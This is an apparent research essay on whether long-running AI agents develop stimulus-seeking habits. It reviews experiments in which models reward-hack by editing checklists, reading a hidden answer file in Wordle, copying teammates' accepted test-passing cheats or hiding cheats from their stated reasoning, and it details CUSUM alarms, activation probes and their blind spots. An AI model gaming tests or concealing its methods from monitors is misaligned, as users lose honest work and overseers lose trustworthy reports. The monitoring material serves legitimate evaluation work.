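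The operator's replies were also a possible stimulus in the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 sent 0.7. These averages cover whole runs, so they do not show whether an agent wrote more often as it received more replies. To test for stimulus-seeking with this setup, researchers could count messages by cycle and compare warm replies with bare acknowledgements.

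Ten cycles may be too few for a fixation to develop. The program also warned agents when their notes became too similar from one cycle to the next. These warnings were rare here, but they would discourage repetition in longer runs. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which gave agents little reason to settle on one thing.

### Models talking to copies of themselves

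The convergence is more striking when two copies of a model talk to each other. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which reports on tests of the models, has a section on what it calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Kyle Fish recalls setting up open-ended conversations between copies of Claude and being surprised that they moved from consciousness to gratitude and then to bliss. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, two copies of Opus 4 switched to Sanskrit and emojis after about 30 rounds and eventually stopped responding.

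Two copies of a model talking to each other can amplify a slight tendency because each responds to the other's output. Suppose every reply is 10% more effusive than the one it answers. After 30 replies, the conversation is about 17 times as effusive as at the start, although neither copy's tendency has changed. An ordinary user would interrupt this by changing the subject.

The topic of conversation varies with the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a later series of tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself (about 50%), and Opus 4.6 about "performativity" (about 46%). Since the setup was the same for every model, the differences in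 topic probably come from differences in training.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had also often named consciousness when Tagliabue and Dung asked them what they would most like to discuss. In the self-conversations, the models may therefore have been acting on a preference they already had, and imitating each other may have taken them further than either would have gone alone. The conversations do not show that talking about consciousness made the models want to talk about it more. Researchers could test that by interrupting with an unrelated question and checking whether the models returned to the topic more readily after 20 turns on it than after two. The eventual silence also fits poorly with a growing appetite for the topic, since it ended the discussion altogether.

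### Cheating again after cheating once

An agent can also repeat an action because it earns a good score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. They call it in-context reward hacking when feedback in the context drives the behavior while the model's weights stay fixed. Alexander Pan's group described such feedback loops in 2024. *COBALT* (2026) reports that recent models still do this in programming tasks. When they get feedback from faulty tests, they often change their code to satisfy the tests instead of the user's request.

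McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, showed that feedback can help a model discover a cheat. In one task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to mark research as finished when it was not. After a low score, it reflected on how to do better and tried again, with all its earlier attempts in context. GPT-4o mini never found the cheat in 10,000 separate attempts, but found it in 2% of runs where it could retry this way. The most successful model found it in up to 97%.

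More attempts alone can't account for GPT-4o mini's result. It had no successes in 10,000 tries, so its true success rate was very probably below 0.03% per try, or at most about 0.3% over ten independent tries. Reflection and feedback must have helped. But each run ended at the first success, so McKee-Reid and colleagues could not tell whether a model that had cheated once became more likely to cheat again.

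In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten games of Wordle, in which a player guesses a hidden word, and kept the entire history in context. The agents could also open a set of files, one of which contained the answer. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had 20 runs. These agents often played several games before they first read the answer, but an agent that had read it once almost always did so again. Roth's group calls this "addictive". Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this test.

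Of the results from long runs, this comes closest to a stimulus-seeking habit. The agents' contact with the answer file rose within a run, and they returned to it repeatedly. But the comparison between agents with and without an earlier cheat is weaker evidence than it seems that one cheat leads to another, because some agents may have been more prone to cheat from the start. If one agent in five read the file in every game and the others never did, the overall rate would be 20% and the rate after an earlier cheat would be 100%, even though no cheat had caused another.

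The late first cheats suggest that something changed during the runs. The simplest possible explanation is that the agents learned where the answer was. An agent can't look up the answer until it knows where to find it, and after that it has an easy way to win every later game. Roth and colleagues also found that agents generally cheated more as games became harder. That is what we would expect from an agent that wants to win and cheats when it needs help. An agent attracted to the file itself would have little reason to read it less in an easy game.

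Telling the agent where the file is before the first game would show how much of the rise in cheating comes from discovering the file. If the agent then cheats from the start as often as it otherwise would in later games, earlier cheating did not contribute to the rise. In a devaluation test, the file could be changed to contain wrong answers after several games, and the instructions could say so. If the agent kept opening the file, its behavior would be harder to explain as only an attempt to win.

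Engländer's group had found that agents often ignored complete solutions they came across. The two results are compatible. Agents may seldom investigate shortcuts, but an agent that has used one successfully has a record of exactly what to do next time.

### Learning a cheat from a teammate

An agent can also pick up a cheat from another agent's record without having tried it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specifically to pass that test, and to report a task they could not complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

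When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table gives results for the same model from several of Vaid's experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
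| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, shown as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| The same accepted cheat, shown as a teammate's | 100% |

Here, the outcome of an action mattered much more than in most of the scoring experiments by Kwon's group. Adding the note about the audit lowered cheating from 96% to 68%, still well above the 44% for agents that had only read the rule about acceptance. Together, these experiments suggest that seeing the method added roughly 24 percentage points and leaving the acceptance in place added roughly another 28. The label was also more informative than an ordinary score, because agents could infer from it that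 the forbidden method worked and that the system apparently tolerated it. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying.

The last two rows are evidence against a personal habit. If an agent's own past success made cheating attractive, a cheat presented as its own should have influenced it at least as much as a teammate's, but the influence was slightly weaker.

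Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on having the full conversation in context. That conversation included the teammate's example, its acceptance and the agent's own cheating on the first problem, any of which could have caused the effect.

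The effect varies widely by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, one planted cheater led to a 30% cheating rate on one problem after three more rounds, but on another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also notes that the developers' models ranked the other way round in a different experiment, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

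In that experiment, reported in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also compared the code agents submitted with their reasoning. Some of the code contained a cheat that the agent either left out of its reasoning or presented there as legitimate. A tester who looks for a habit only in an agent's reasoning could therefore miss one that is plain from its actions.

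### Long tasks with an attractive distraction

The best-known story of an agent leaving its work for something pleasant comes from Anthropic. In October 2024, the company reported that Claude left a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park while staff were recording a demonstration of it operating a computer. A single event can't show a growing tendency, and this one could have been a stray click followed by a few plausible next steps.

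No published study appears to have measured whether an agent's contact with an input it prefers grows during a long, real task. Agents in the goal drift studies work through long tasks but face a competing goal, and those in the cheating experiments can take a shortcut to their assigned goal. Ren's group measured repeated contact with images that models strongly preferred, but those models had no other task.

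The trading simulation could supply much of the missing evidence. Researchers could add an optional feed that has no bearing on the fund and takes one tool call to open. In some runs, the feed would show items the model had ranked highly beforehand, and in others, items it had ranked near zero. If the agent opened the feed of highly ranked items more and more often over 200 quarters but opened the other at a steady rate, losing track of its goal would not explain the difference, though copying might still enlarge it.

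## Separating habit from copying and catching it in a running agent

Suppose an agent in a long trading task opens an amusing feed more and more often. It may be copying its earlier calls, acting on a preference it had from the start, or losing track of its goal. These explanations predict different behavior when a tester changes the feed, charges for it, or rewrites the record of past visits. A tester can make these changes one at a time in a laboratory, but the operator of a working agent usually can't, and needs a statistic that triggers an alarm when visits start to rise.

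### Six tests

Some of the tests proposed below have precedents, but no published study appears to have run all of them on an agent. Suppose, for example, that one tool returns jokes, another returns dull status messages, and neither helps with the task.

1. Log every avoidable contact with the jokes, and every opportunity for one.
2. Midway through the run, swap the two tools' results.
3. Make the jokes worthless and see whether the agent still asks for them.
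4. Charge for each joke in steps or task points, and raise the price.
5. Give a fresh copy of the model the same history of actions with neutral results in place of the jokes.
6. Reset the context and see whether the tendency disappears.

The instructions should state from the start what each tool returns. Otherwise the agent may settle on one tool because it has no information about what the other returns.

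The tester can save the context at, say, step 400 and continue the run separately under each condition, so that no test disturbs another. The harness also has to restore any files the agent has changed since that step. Continuations of the same run share a history, so the tester should average them and treat each original run as one observation.

### Logging contact and swapping the tools

Deciding which contacts are avoidable is hard because a task usually has several good solutions. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, therefore define drift relative to a set of acceptable paths. By the same logic, a visit to a website is avoidable only if no reasonable way of doing the task includes it. If people judge the visits, they should not know whether each came early or late in the run, because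 they may judge the late ones more harshly.

The tester should also decide in advance which runs to discard because a tool or the logging failed. Arjmandi built such rules into his game-playing agent, and they excluded four of its first eight runs.

The swap shows whether the agent follows the jokes or stays with the tool, but an agent that stays may not have noticed the change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar test of Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur chose between two slot machines, one paying 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 trials. With some random seeds, Centaur showed no sign of adjusting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the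 absence of a goal. The tester should therefore announce the swap and, in separate runs, swap two tools the agent needs for the task, to see how quickly it adapts when the task gives it a reason to.

### Devaluing the jokes and charging for them

The tester can devalue the jokes by replacing them with the same sentence every time and telling the agent about the change. The tester should then use paired comparisons to confirm that the model no longer prefers the joke tool's output to a status message. As in the experiments with rats, the tool should deliver nothing during the test, perhaps only a notice that its results will come at the end.

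Qin and colleagues inserted unrelated turns between each lesson and its test. A tester could likewise announce the devaluation to the agent, give it ten steps of unrelated work, and then score its first decision about the joke tool.

An agent may adjust to the devaluation and still fail the swap. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that experiments which change only an outcome's value can't distinguish an animal that makes a new plan from one that relies on stored predictions about what its actions lead to. Those predictions stay correct when the jokes lose their value but become wrong when the jokes move to the other tool.

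One test compares the most points the agent will give up for a joke at the start of the run with the most it will give up at the end. The points must count toward the agent's final score, unlike the coins in Tagliabue and Dung's rooms of letters. The tester also needs runs of the same length in which the tool returns dull messages instead of jokes, since an agent might become careless with points in any long run.

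### Neutral histories and resets

The neutral history measures copying. To make it, the tester takes the record of a real run and replaces every joke with a status message of about the same length. One fresh copy of the model gets this edited record, a second gets the original with its jokes, and a third gets no record. The tester tells all three that the tool will return jokes from now on, so they have the same reason to call it and differ only in their context.

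This control is necessary because a model may repeat an earlier action that nothing rewarded, as Kwon and colleagues found with programs. They also found that earlier attempts helped about as much when scrambled, while attempts at a different task did not help. A neutral result should therefore keep the format of the original, so that the tester changes the record's appeal without changing its look.

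A yoked control tests whether the jokes must follow the agent's own action, which the neutral history does not show. One agent's calls bring jokes, and its twin receives the same jokes at the same steps whatever it does. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used yoked twins in an experiment that trained the weights of language models. The copies whose actions had controlled their rewards later learned differently from their twins. The researchers also tested the copies on the reverse of the rule they had practised, where repeating the practised answer could not help. Whether control over rewards has a similar effect within a context is unknown.

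A reset should erase a tendency that exists only in the context. The reset will seem to fail if the agent has saved a note recommending the joke tool, so the tester must clear the agent's notes and files too. El Hamraoui's group makes a related point about drift whose cause remains in the environment, such as a web page with misleading instructions. Rolling back the messages doesn't remove the page, so the agent will encounter it again. If the tendency comes back after a reset, a preference from training should be at full strength immediately, while a habit would have to grow again.

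### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Useful for the task | Fixed preference | Copying | Lost goal | Stimulus-seeking habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log contact per opportunity | Rises when the task needs it | Steady from the start | Drifts up in some runs, down in others | Rises along with other off-task actions | Rises, and faster after jokes than after dull messages |
| Swap the tools | Follows the useful result | Follows the jokes | Stays with the old tool | No clear pattern | Follows the jokes, unless the habit is tied to the tool |
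| Devalue the jokes | Stops once they no longer help | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues, unless the agent pursues the jokes as a goal |
| Raise the price | Stops when the price exceeds the benefit | Same limit early and late | Price matters little | Price matters little until someone restates the goal | Limit rises with the number of jokes seen |
| Neutral history | Lower than with the real history | Same with either history or none | Same with either history, lower with none | Same with either history, lower with none | Lower than with the real history |
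| Reset the context | Returns when the task needs it | Returns at once | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears, then grows again with contact |

No single test identifies a habit. A habit tied to one tool looks like copying in both the swap and the devaluation test, because the agent keeps calling the same tool. Only the neutral history separates them, since copying should be just as strong when the earlier calls returned nothing attractive. The predictions for copying assume that the model repeats actions in proportion to their share of the record. A model that copies at a higher rate than that could also show a rise on average, but the rise would still appear with neutral results.

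### One agent through the battery

A hypothetical experiment has 20 runs of 400 steps each. Tool A returns jokes and tool B returns status messages. The table gives invented results as the average number of calls per 100 steps.

| Condition | Calls to A | Calls to B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Steps 301–400 | 10 | 2 |
| After the swap (B now returns the jokes) | 4 | 8 |
| After the devaluation | 4 | 2 |
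| Fresh copy, real history | 10 | 2 |
| Fresh copy, neutral history | 4 | 2 |
| Fresh copy, no history | 2 | 2 |

The agent's instructions specified which tool returned jokes, but it showed no preference at first, calling both tools equally often. Calls to tool A then rose by 8. The neutral history produces a rise of 2, which is the part due to copying. The other 6 depend on the earlier calls having returned jokes.

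The swap gives the same split. Tool A keeps the 2 extra calls that come from copying, and the 6 that depend on the jokes move to tool B. After the devaluation, only the extra calls from copying remain. This agent is pursuing jokes as a goal, so it does not have a habit in the laboratory sense.

The agent could still meet the working definition through the price test if its limit rises from 1 point to 3 over the run but stays at 1 in runs with dull messages. If a reset brings the rate back to 2 and it climbs again over the next 400 steps, the tendency is probably stored in the context.

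Twenty runs would be enough for an effect this large. If the number of calls to A varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 under the real history and 4 under the neutral one, the difference of 6 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{20} + \frac{4^2}{20}} \approx 1.6$$

and is almost four standard errors from zero. A difference of 2 would be well within the range of chance.

### The cumulative-sum test

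An operator who wants to catch such a rise while the agent is working can use the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It needs two rates, a normal one and a raised one that the operator wants to detect. Suppose these are 2% and 10% of steps. At each step, the operator updates a running sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

If the step is a contact, $x_t = \ln(0.10/0.02) \approx 1.61$, because a contact is five times as likely at the raised rate. For any other step, $x_t = \ln(0.90/0.98) \approx -0.085$. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't make it so negative that it hides a later rise. The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold.

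One isolated contact lifts the sum to 1.61, and 19 quiet steps bring it back to zero. Four contacts with no more than 21 other steps between them push it past 4.6. At the normal rate, the sum tends to fall by about 0.05 per step. At the raised rate, it gains on average

$$0.10 \times 1.61 - 0.90 \times 0.085 \approx 0.084$$

per step, so it reaches a threshold of 4.6 in about 55 steps and a threshold of 9.2 in about 110.

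The higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer. Gary Lorden's 1971 work on change detection shows that a threshold of *h* gives an average of at least $e^h$ steps between false alarms, which is about 100 steps for 4.6 and about 10,000 for 9.2. Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the delay and squares the bound. The actual average can be well above the bound. If contacts were independent at exactly 2%, a threshold of 4.6 would give a false alarm only about once in 4,000 steps.

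Smaller rises take much longer to detect. *Trivium* (2026) gives the general rule that the delay grows with the threshold divided by how much the new behaviour differs from the old. A test designed for a rise from 2% to 4% gains only about 0.008 per step, so it would need around 580 steps to reach a threshold of 4.6.

### Dependent steps and unknown baselines

These figures are correct only if steps are independent, and an agent's steps are not. Suppose every visit to a website takes three calls in a row, to open the page, scroll and follow a link. With one visit every 150 steps, the contact rate is still 2%. But three contacts in a row add 4.83, which exceeds a threshold of 4.6, so the operator gets a false alarm every 150 steps even though the agent hasn't changed.

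Counting each visit once solves that problem, but copying creates a subtler one, because each contact makes another more likely for as long as it remains in the context. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in the probability of each step given the steps before it. To do this, the operator would replace the fixed 2% with an estimate of how likely a contact normally is given the recent history, so an ordinary burst of contacts would add little to the sum.

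The operator also has to know the normal rate. If it is 4% instead of 2%, the average time between false alarms at a threshold of 4.6 falls from about 4,000 steps to a few hundred. Above about 5%, the sum climbs even though nothing has changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods often assume a known or simple baseline, which is unrealistic for language model output. It develops alternatives called e-detectors, which work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets are designed so that the expected winnings don't grow while the claim is true.

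### Changing task phases

Changes in task phase are a main source of false alarms. An agent that spends 300 steps analysing spreadsheets and then turns to web research will meet more links, and more of them will be entertaining. If its normal contact rate is 2% in the first phase and 8% in the second, a test set for 2% will reach 4.6 after about 90 steps of ordinary research.

Counting opportunities instead of steps removes much of the difference. The operator can also give each phase its own rates. In a research phase with a normal rate of 8%, a test for a rise to 24% adds 1.10 for a contact and subtracts 0.19 for any other step, so a single contact counts for less than it would during spreadsheet work. The sum can carry over from one phase to the next.

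The phase labels must come from the task, not from the agent's behaviour. An agent drawn to a website might keep finding reasons to do more web research. If the operator labels those steps "research" because the agent was browsing, the higher allowance for the research phase will hide the habit.

The opening steps of a run are also a poor baseline, because a habit may already be forming. A better baseline is a separate set of runs of the same task, with dull content in place of the attractive content. Those runs go through the same phases, so the operator can compare contact rates at the same point in the task.

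### What a transcript leaves out

CUSUM needs only a log, but a log can leave things out, most obviously the stimulus itself. If the log records only that the agent opened an image file, nobody can later tell whether the image was a chart or a pattern optimised to attract the model.

Berg and Kaiser demonstrated that a complete transcript can also miss influences that exist only in the KV cache. Even if an operator can rebuild the cache from the text, a reader can't see what the cache contains.

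Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much this hidden record matters. Their monitors were small sets of extra weights, switched on after a conversation ended, that used the stored activations to answer a question about it. The researchers first added a random vector, with either a positive or a negative sign, to the model's activations. The monitors learned to identify the sign even though the text gave no clue to it. This shows that a monitor can detect information missing from the transcript, at least when researchers have inserted it into the activations.

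They then tested whether the monitors could detect when a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the original activations, and others read activations from an altered version, such as the same conversation pasted into a single message. The original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When nobody has tampered with the model, most of the information needed for monitoring seems to be recoverable from the text. However, the task had one-word answers, and a tendency that builds up over thousands of steps might behave differently.

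Asking the model is a poor substitute for reading its activations. In the same experiments, the models' answers about whether the hint had changed their choice reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.80, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for monitors reading the original activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models did not report an injected pain direction however the researchers phrased the question. The models named only what was already present in the words they had written.

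### Activation probes as alarms

Ren's group and others have trained probes that predict which of two inputs a model will prefer. An operator could run such a probe each time the agent is about to choose a tool, though nobody seems to have tried this. If the score for the joke tool rose before the visits did, the probe would give an earlier warning than a count of visits. The score might also rise simply because the context is full of jokes, so the operator would need to compare it with scores from runs in which the agent saw the jokes without having asked for them.

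Probes that rank cases well can still make poor alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that had just read a tool result containing a hidden malicious instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the instruction, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of 38 dangerous cases. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%. Monitors did better at the simpler task of recognising high-stakes messages. The best had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of these messages at the 5% false-alarm threshold.

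False alarms also add up over a run. If each check has a false-alarm probability *p* and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 5%, this is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Keeping it at 5% over 400 checks would require a *p* of about 0.013%.

Calibrating on whole runs is simpler. The operator records the highest score from each safe run and sets the threshold from those maxima. Gao shows that this takes at least 59 independent safe runs for 95% confidence that at most 5% of future safe runs will trigger an alarm, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Five runs would be too few even if they contained ten thousand steps in total.

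*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and many-turn conversations, the conditions in which a habit would develop. The scores from a probe trained on short prompts may therefore change as the context grows, even if the agent's preferences stay the same.

### Published drift detectors

Published detectors are designed to catch failures and declining accuracy rather than returns to an attractive input, but their results show how the statistics behave on real models. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on healthy runs to predict each step from the previous ones. The inputs included a numerical summary of the text and the tool the agent had called. A CUSUM then accumulated the prediction errors. Dubey deliberately introduced faults into many of the 2,823 runs in the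 collection.

| Fault | Share detected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors trigger further errors | 17–100% |
| Goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitors caught abrupt changes of goal but missed slow ones, and a stimulus-seeking habit would probably develop slowly. Each visit would also resemble earlier visits, so a monitor that responds to surprising steps might react less as the habit grew. Counting contacts directly avoids this problem.

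The monitors needed recalibration for every deployment. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on an agent using Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to one using Llama-3.1-8B on a matching task, the monitor ranked runs no better than chance and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama runs, its AUROC was 0.885. An operator who changes the model therefore has to collect new healthy runs.

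Simple rules did better than the statistical monitor where Dubey could say exactly what a correct run should contain. A rule that recomputed an agent's totals from its tool results caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. A comparable rule for stimulus-seeking would flag visits to a fixed list of sites that the task never needs, although it would miss any site nobody thought to include.

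A second language model that reads the transcript can also help catch the habit. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected all 21 abrupt goal changes in a labelled sample and 55% of failures overall, with false alarms in about 5% of healthy cases. It would have to read a long stretch of the run to detect a slow rise in stimulus-seeking.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran into an extreme case of the baseline problem. Models tracked a budget, an inventory or something similar over 100 turns, answering one question per turn. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder. Those conversations were supposed to define normal behaviour, so most detectors, when applied to accuracy, had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. GPT-4o-mini's replies also became more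 alike as they became less accurate. An agent that has lost track of its task may therefore look unusually consistent, and a tester could mistake that consistency for a habit.

Şenol then replaced the history with a correct summary, which kept accuracy high and left only the planned changes in difficulty to detect. A CUSUM with settings developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. Its design was partly at fault, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A redesigned version caught 14 of 18 in Llama but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a change. Both versions required knowing whether each answer was right, which an operator usually doesn't know, whereas contacts with a stimulus are easier to observe.

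In Şenol's simulations, combining runs made smaller drops in accuracy detectable. Detectors monitoring one 100-turn conversation reliably caught only drops of about 50 percentage points, but they caught drops of 20 points with six conversations combined and 10 points with 18. Combining runs should also help detect changes in contact rates if many agents change together, for instance because a popular website has added an entertaining feed. If the rates of ten agents all rose from 2% to 10%, the sum of their terms would reach 4.6 in about six steps.

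If only one of the ten agents changes, it adds 0.084 per step to the combined sum while the other nine together subtract about 0.46, so the alarm may never go off. An operator therefore needs a separate sum for each agent as well as the combined one. Ten separate sums produce about ten times as many false alarms as one. Raising each threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3, compensates for this but delays detection by about 27 steps.

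## Setting up long deployments with this risk in mind

Before letting an agent run for days, an operator has to decide what stays in its context, when to clear that context, what feedback the agent sees and what it can save. Each decision affects how well the agent does its job and could also affect whether it develops a stimulus-seeking habit. Researchers have measured the effects on job performance much more directly, so most of the advice here about habits is inferred from shorter experiments.

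### Raw history or summaries

A raw history gives an agent more of its own actions to copy than a summary does, and a very long one also makes the agent worse at its work. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on up to 40 tasks in one session with their results on the same tasks in fresh sessions. When the harness summarised older history near a limit of 200,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. With a limit of a million tokens on the programming tasks, agents kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 7.1 and DeepSeek 15.1.

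Summaries can also make an agent fail tasks it could otherwise solve. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. They interrupted the agent partway through, replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long, and let it continue. With summaries from 12 different models, it succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best model's summaries. The agent was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so an agent allowed more should do better.

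The harm from summarizing the context depended on where the agent kept its progress. Late summaries did little harm in a programming task (86.1% success), because the code was still on disk. In web research, success fell from 52.9% with early summaries to 34.6% with late ones, because the evidence existed only in the context. An operator can therefore make summaries safer by having the agent write its findings to a file as it works.

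A summary can also preserve the behaviour it was supposed to remove. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction, an agent can't tell a plan it wrote itself from a fact the environment established. It could mistake an idle intention to check an entertaining site again for part of the task. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents wrote 24 summaries after failing a puzzle. In 15 of them, they instructed the next attempt to continue the failed plan, and in none did they propose a different one. One remedy is to check each entry in a summary against the history and delete whatever the history doesn't support. The harness should also copy the goal from the original instructions instead of letting the agent restate it.

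### Failed actions

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners keep failed actions in context so that the model can see what went wrong, while others clear old tool results to save space.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B in a text simulation of household tasks. They paused runs and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, leaving the simulated house unchanged. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. Deleting one existing failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points.

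However, deletion can backfire. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters). When the harness deleted a failed call and let the model try again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the model faced the same context that had produced the mistake. Keeping the call word for word also encouraged repetition. Among four possible actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen it fail. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of this kind of effect.

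A description seems the best default because it keeps the warning and leaves nothing to copy. Written summaries had a similar effect in experiments by Kwon's group. A harness could likewise record only that the agent opened an unrelated page, though nobody appears to have tried this.

### When to reset

In a post about its coding harness, Anthropic describes resets in which a fresh agent starts from a structured handoff note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit, and compaction didn't fix this. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, and Anthropic removed the resets. Resets add time and tokens, and the new agent has only the information in the note, so an operator should test whether a particular model needs them.

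Telling an agent to ignore part of its context is a poor substitute for removing that part. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open-weight models on two sets of factual questions, with a simulated user who insisted on a wrong answer and then withdrew it. Retractions and instructions to ignore the earlier pressure fully restored normal answers in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. A neutral summary did so in 11, and deleting the exchange did so in all 14. The study used conversations rather than agent runs, but a habit that depends on the context should be similarly hard to remove with instructions.

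A reset also doesn't undo changes the agent has made to the outside world. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish drift in which the agent only read things from drift in which it changed something, for example by sending an email. In the second case, someone has to reverse the change or decide that it can stand, so an operator should require approval for actions that can't be undone.

### Steps lost in a 2,000-step run

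Suppose an agent has 2,000 steps for a task. It spends 2% of them on an entertaining website up to step 1,000 and 10% after that. Each visit takes one step, and only visits above the normal 2% count as lost. A reset brings the rate back to 2% but costs 20 steps while the new agent reads its notes and files. With no reset, the agent loses

$$(0.10 - 0.02) \times 1000 = 80 \text{ steps}$$

Resetting every 500 steps means three resets, which take 60 steps in total. If the habit needs 1,000 steps of accumulated context to appear, it never does, and those 60 steps are the only loss. But if a single page triggers the habit just after the reset at step 1,000, the higher rate lasts until step 1,500 and wastes another 40 steps. In that case, the operator would have lost fewer steps by never resetting the agent.

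With a cumulative-sum alarm at the higher threshold of 9.2, the operator detects the rise after about 110 steps and resets once. If the habit doesn't return in the last 890 steps, the agent loses about 9 steps to the website and 20 to the reset. False alarms add at most 4 steps on average if steps are independent.

| Policy | Lost to the website | Lost to resets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 80 | 0 | 80 |
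| Reset every 500 steps, habit builds slowly | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Reset every 500 steps, one page sets it off | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reset after an alarm | 9 | 20 | 29 |

Scheduled resets are better than doing nothing only if each one sets the agent back by less than about 27 steps when the habit builds slowly, or 13 steps when a single page triggers it. If the agent is drawn to the site because of its training or its saved notes, no reset will help for long.

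Even the worst total here is only 5% of the run. A bad summary at a reset can lose the whole task, so the risk of stimulus-seeking alone is a weak reason to reset on a schedule. Resetting only when an alarm goes off is a better tradeoff, provided the operator has measured the normal rate.

### Goal reminders and an external supervisor

Reminding the agent of its goal takes only a few tokens. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from the intended behaviour levelled off over a conversation and that reminders reduced it. Menon and colleagues found that a more explicit system prompt helped some models resist the drift in a history inherited from GPT-4o mini, but the benefit varied between model families. Reminders are worth including, though they should help only an agent that has lost track of its goal.

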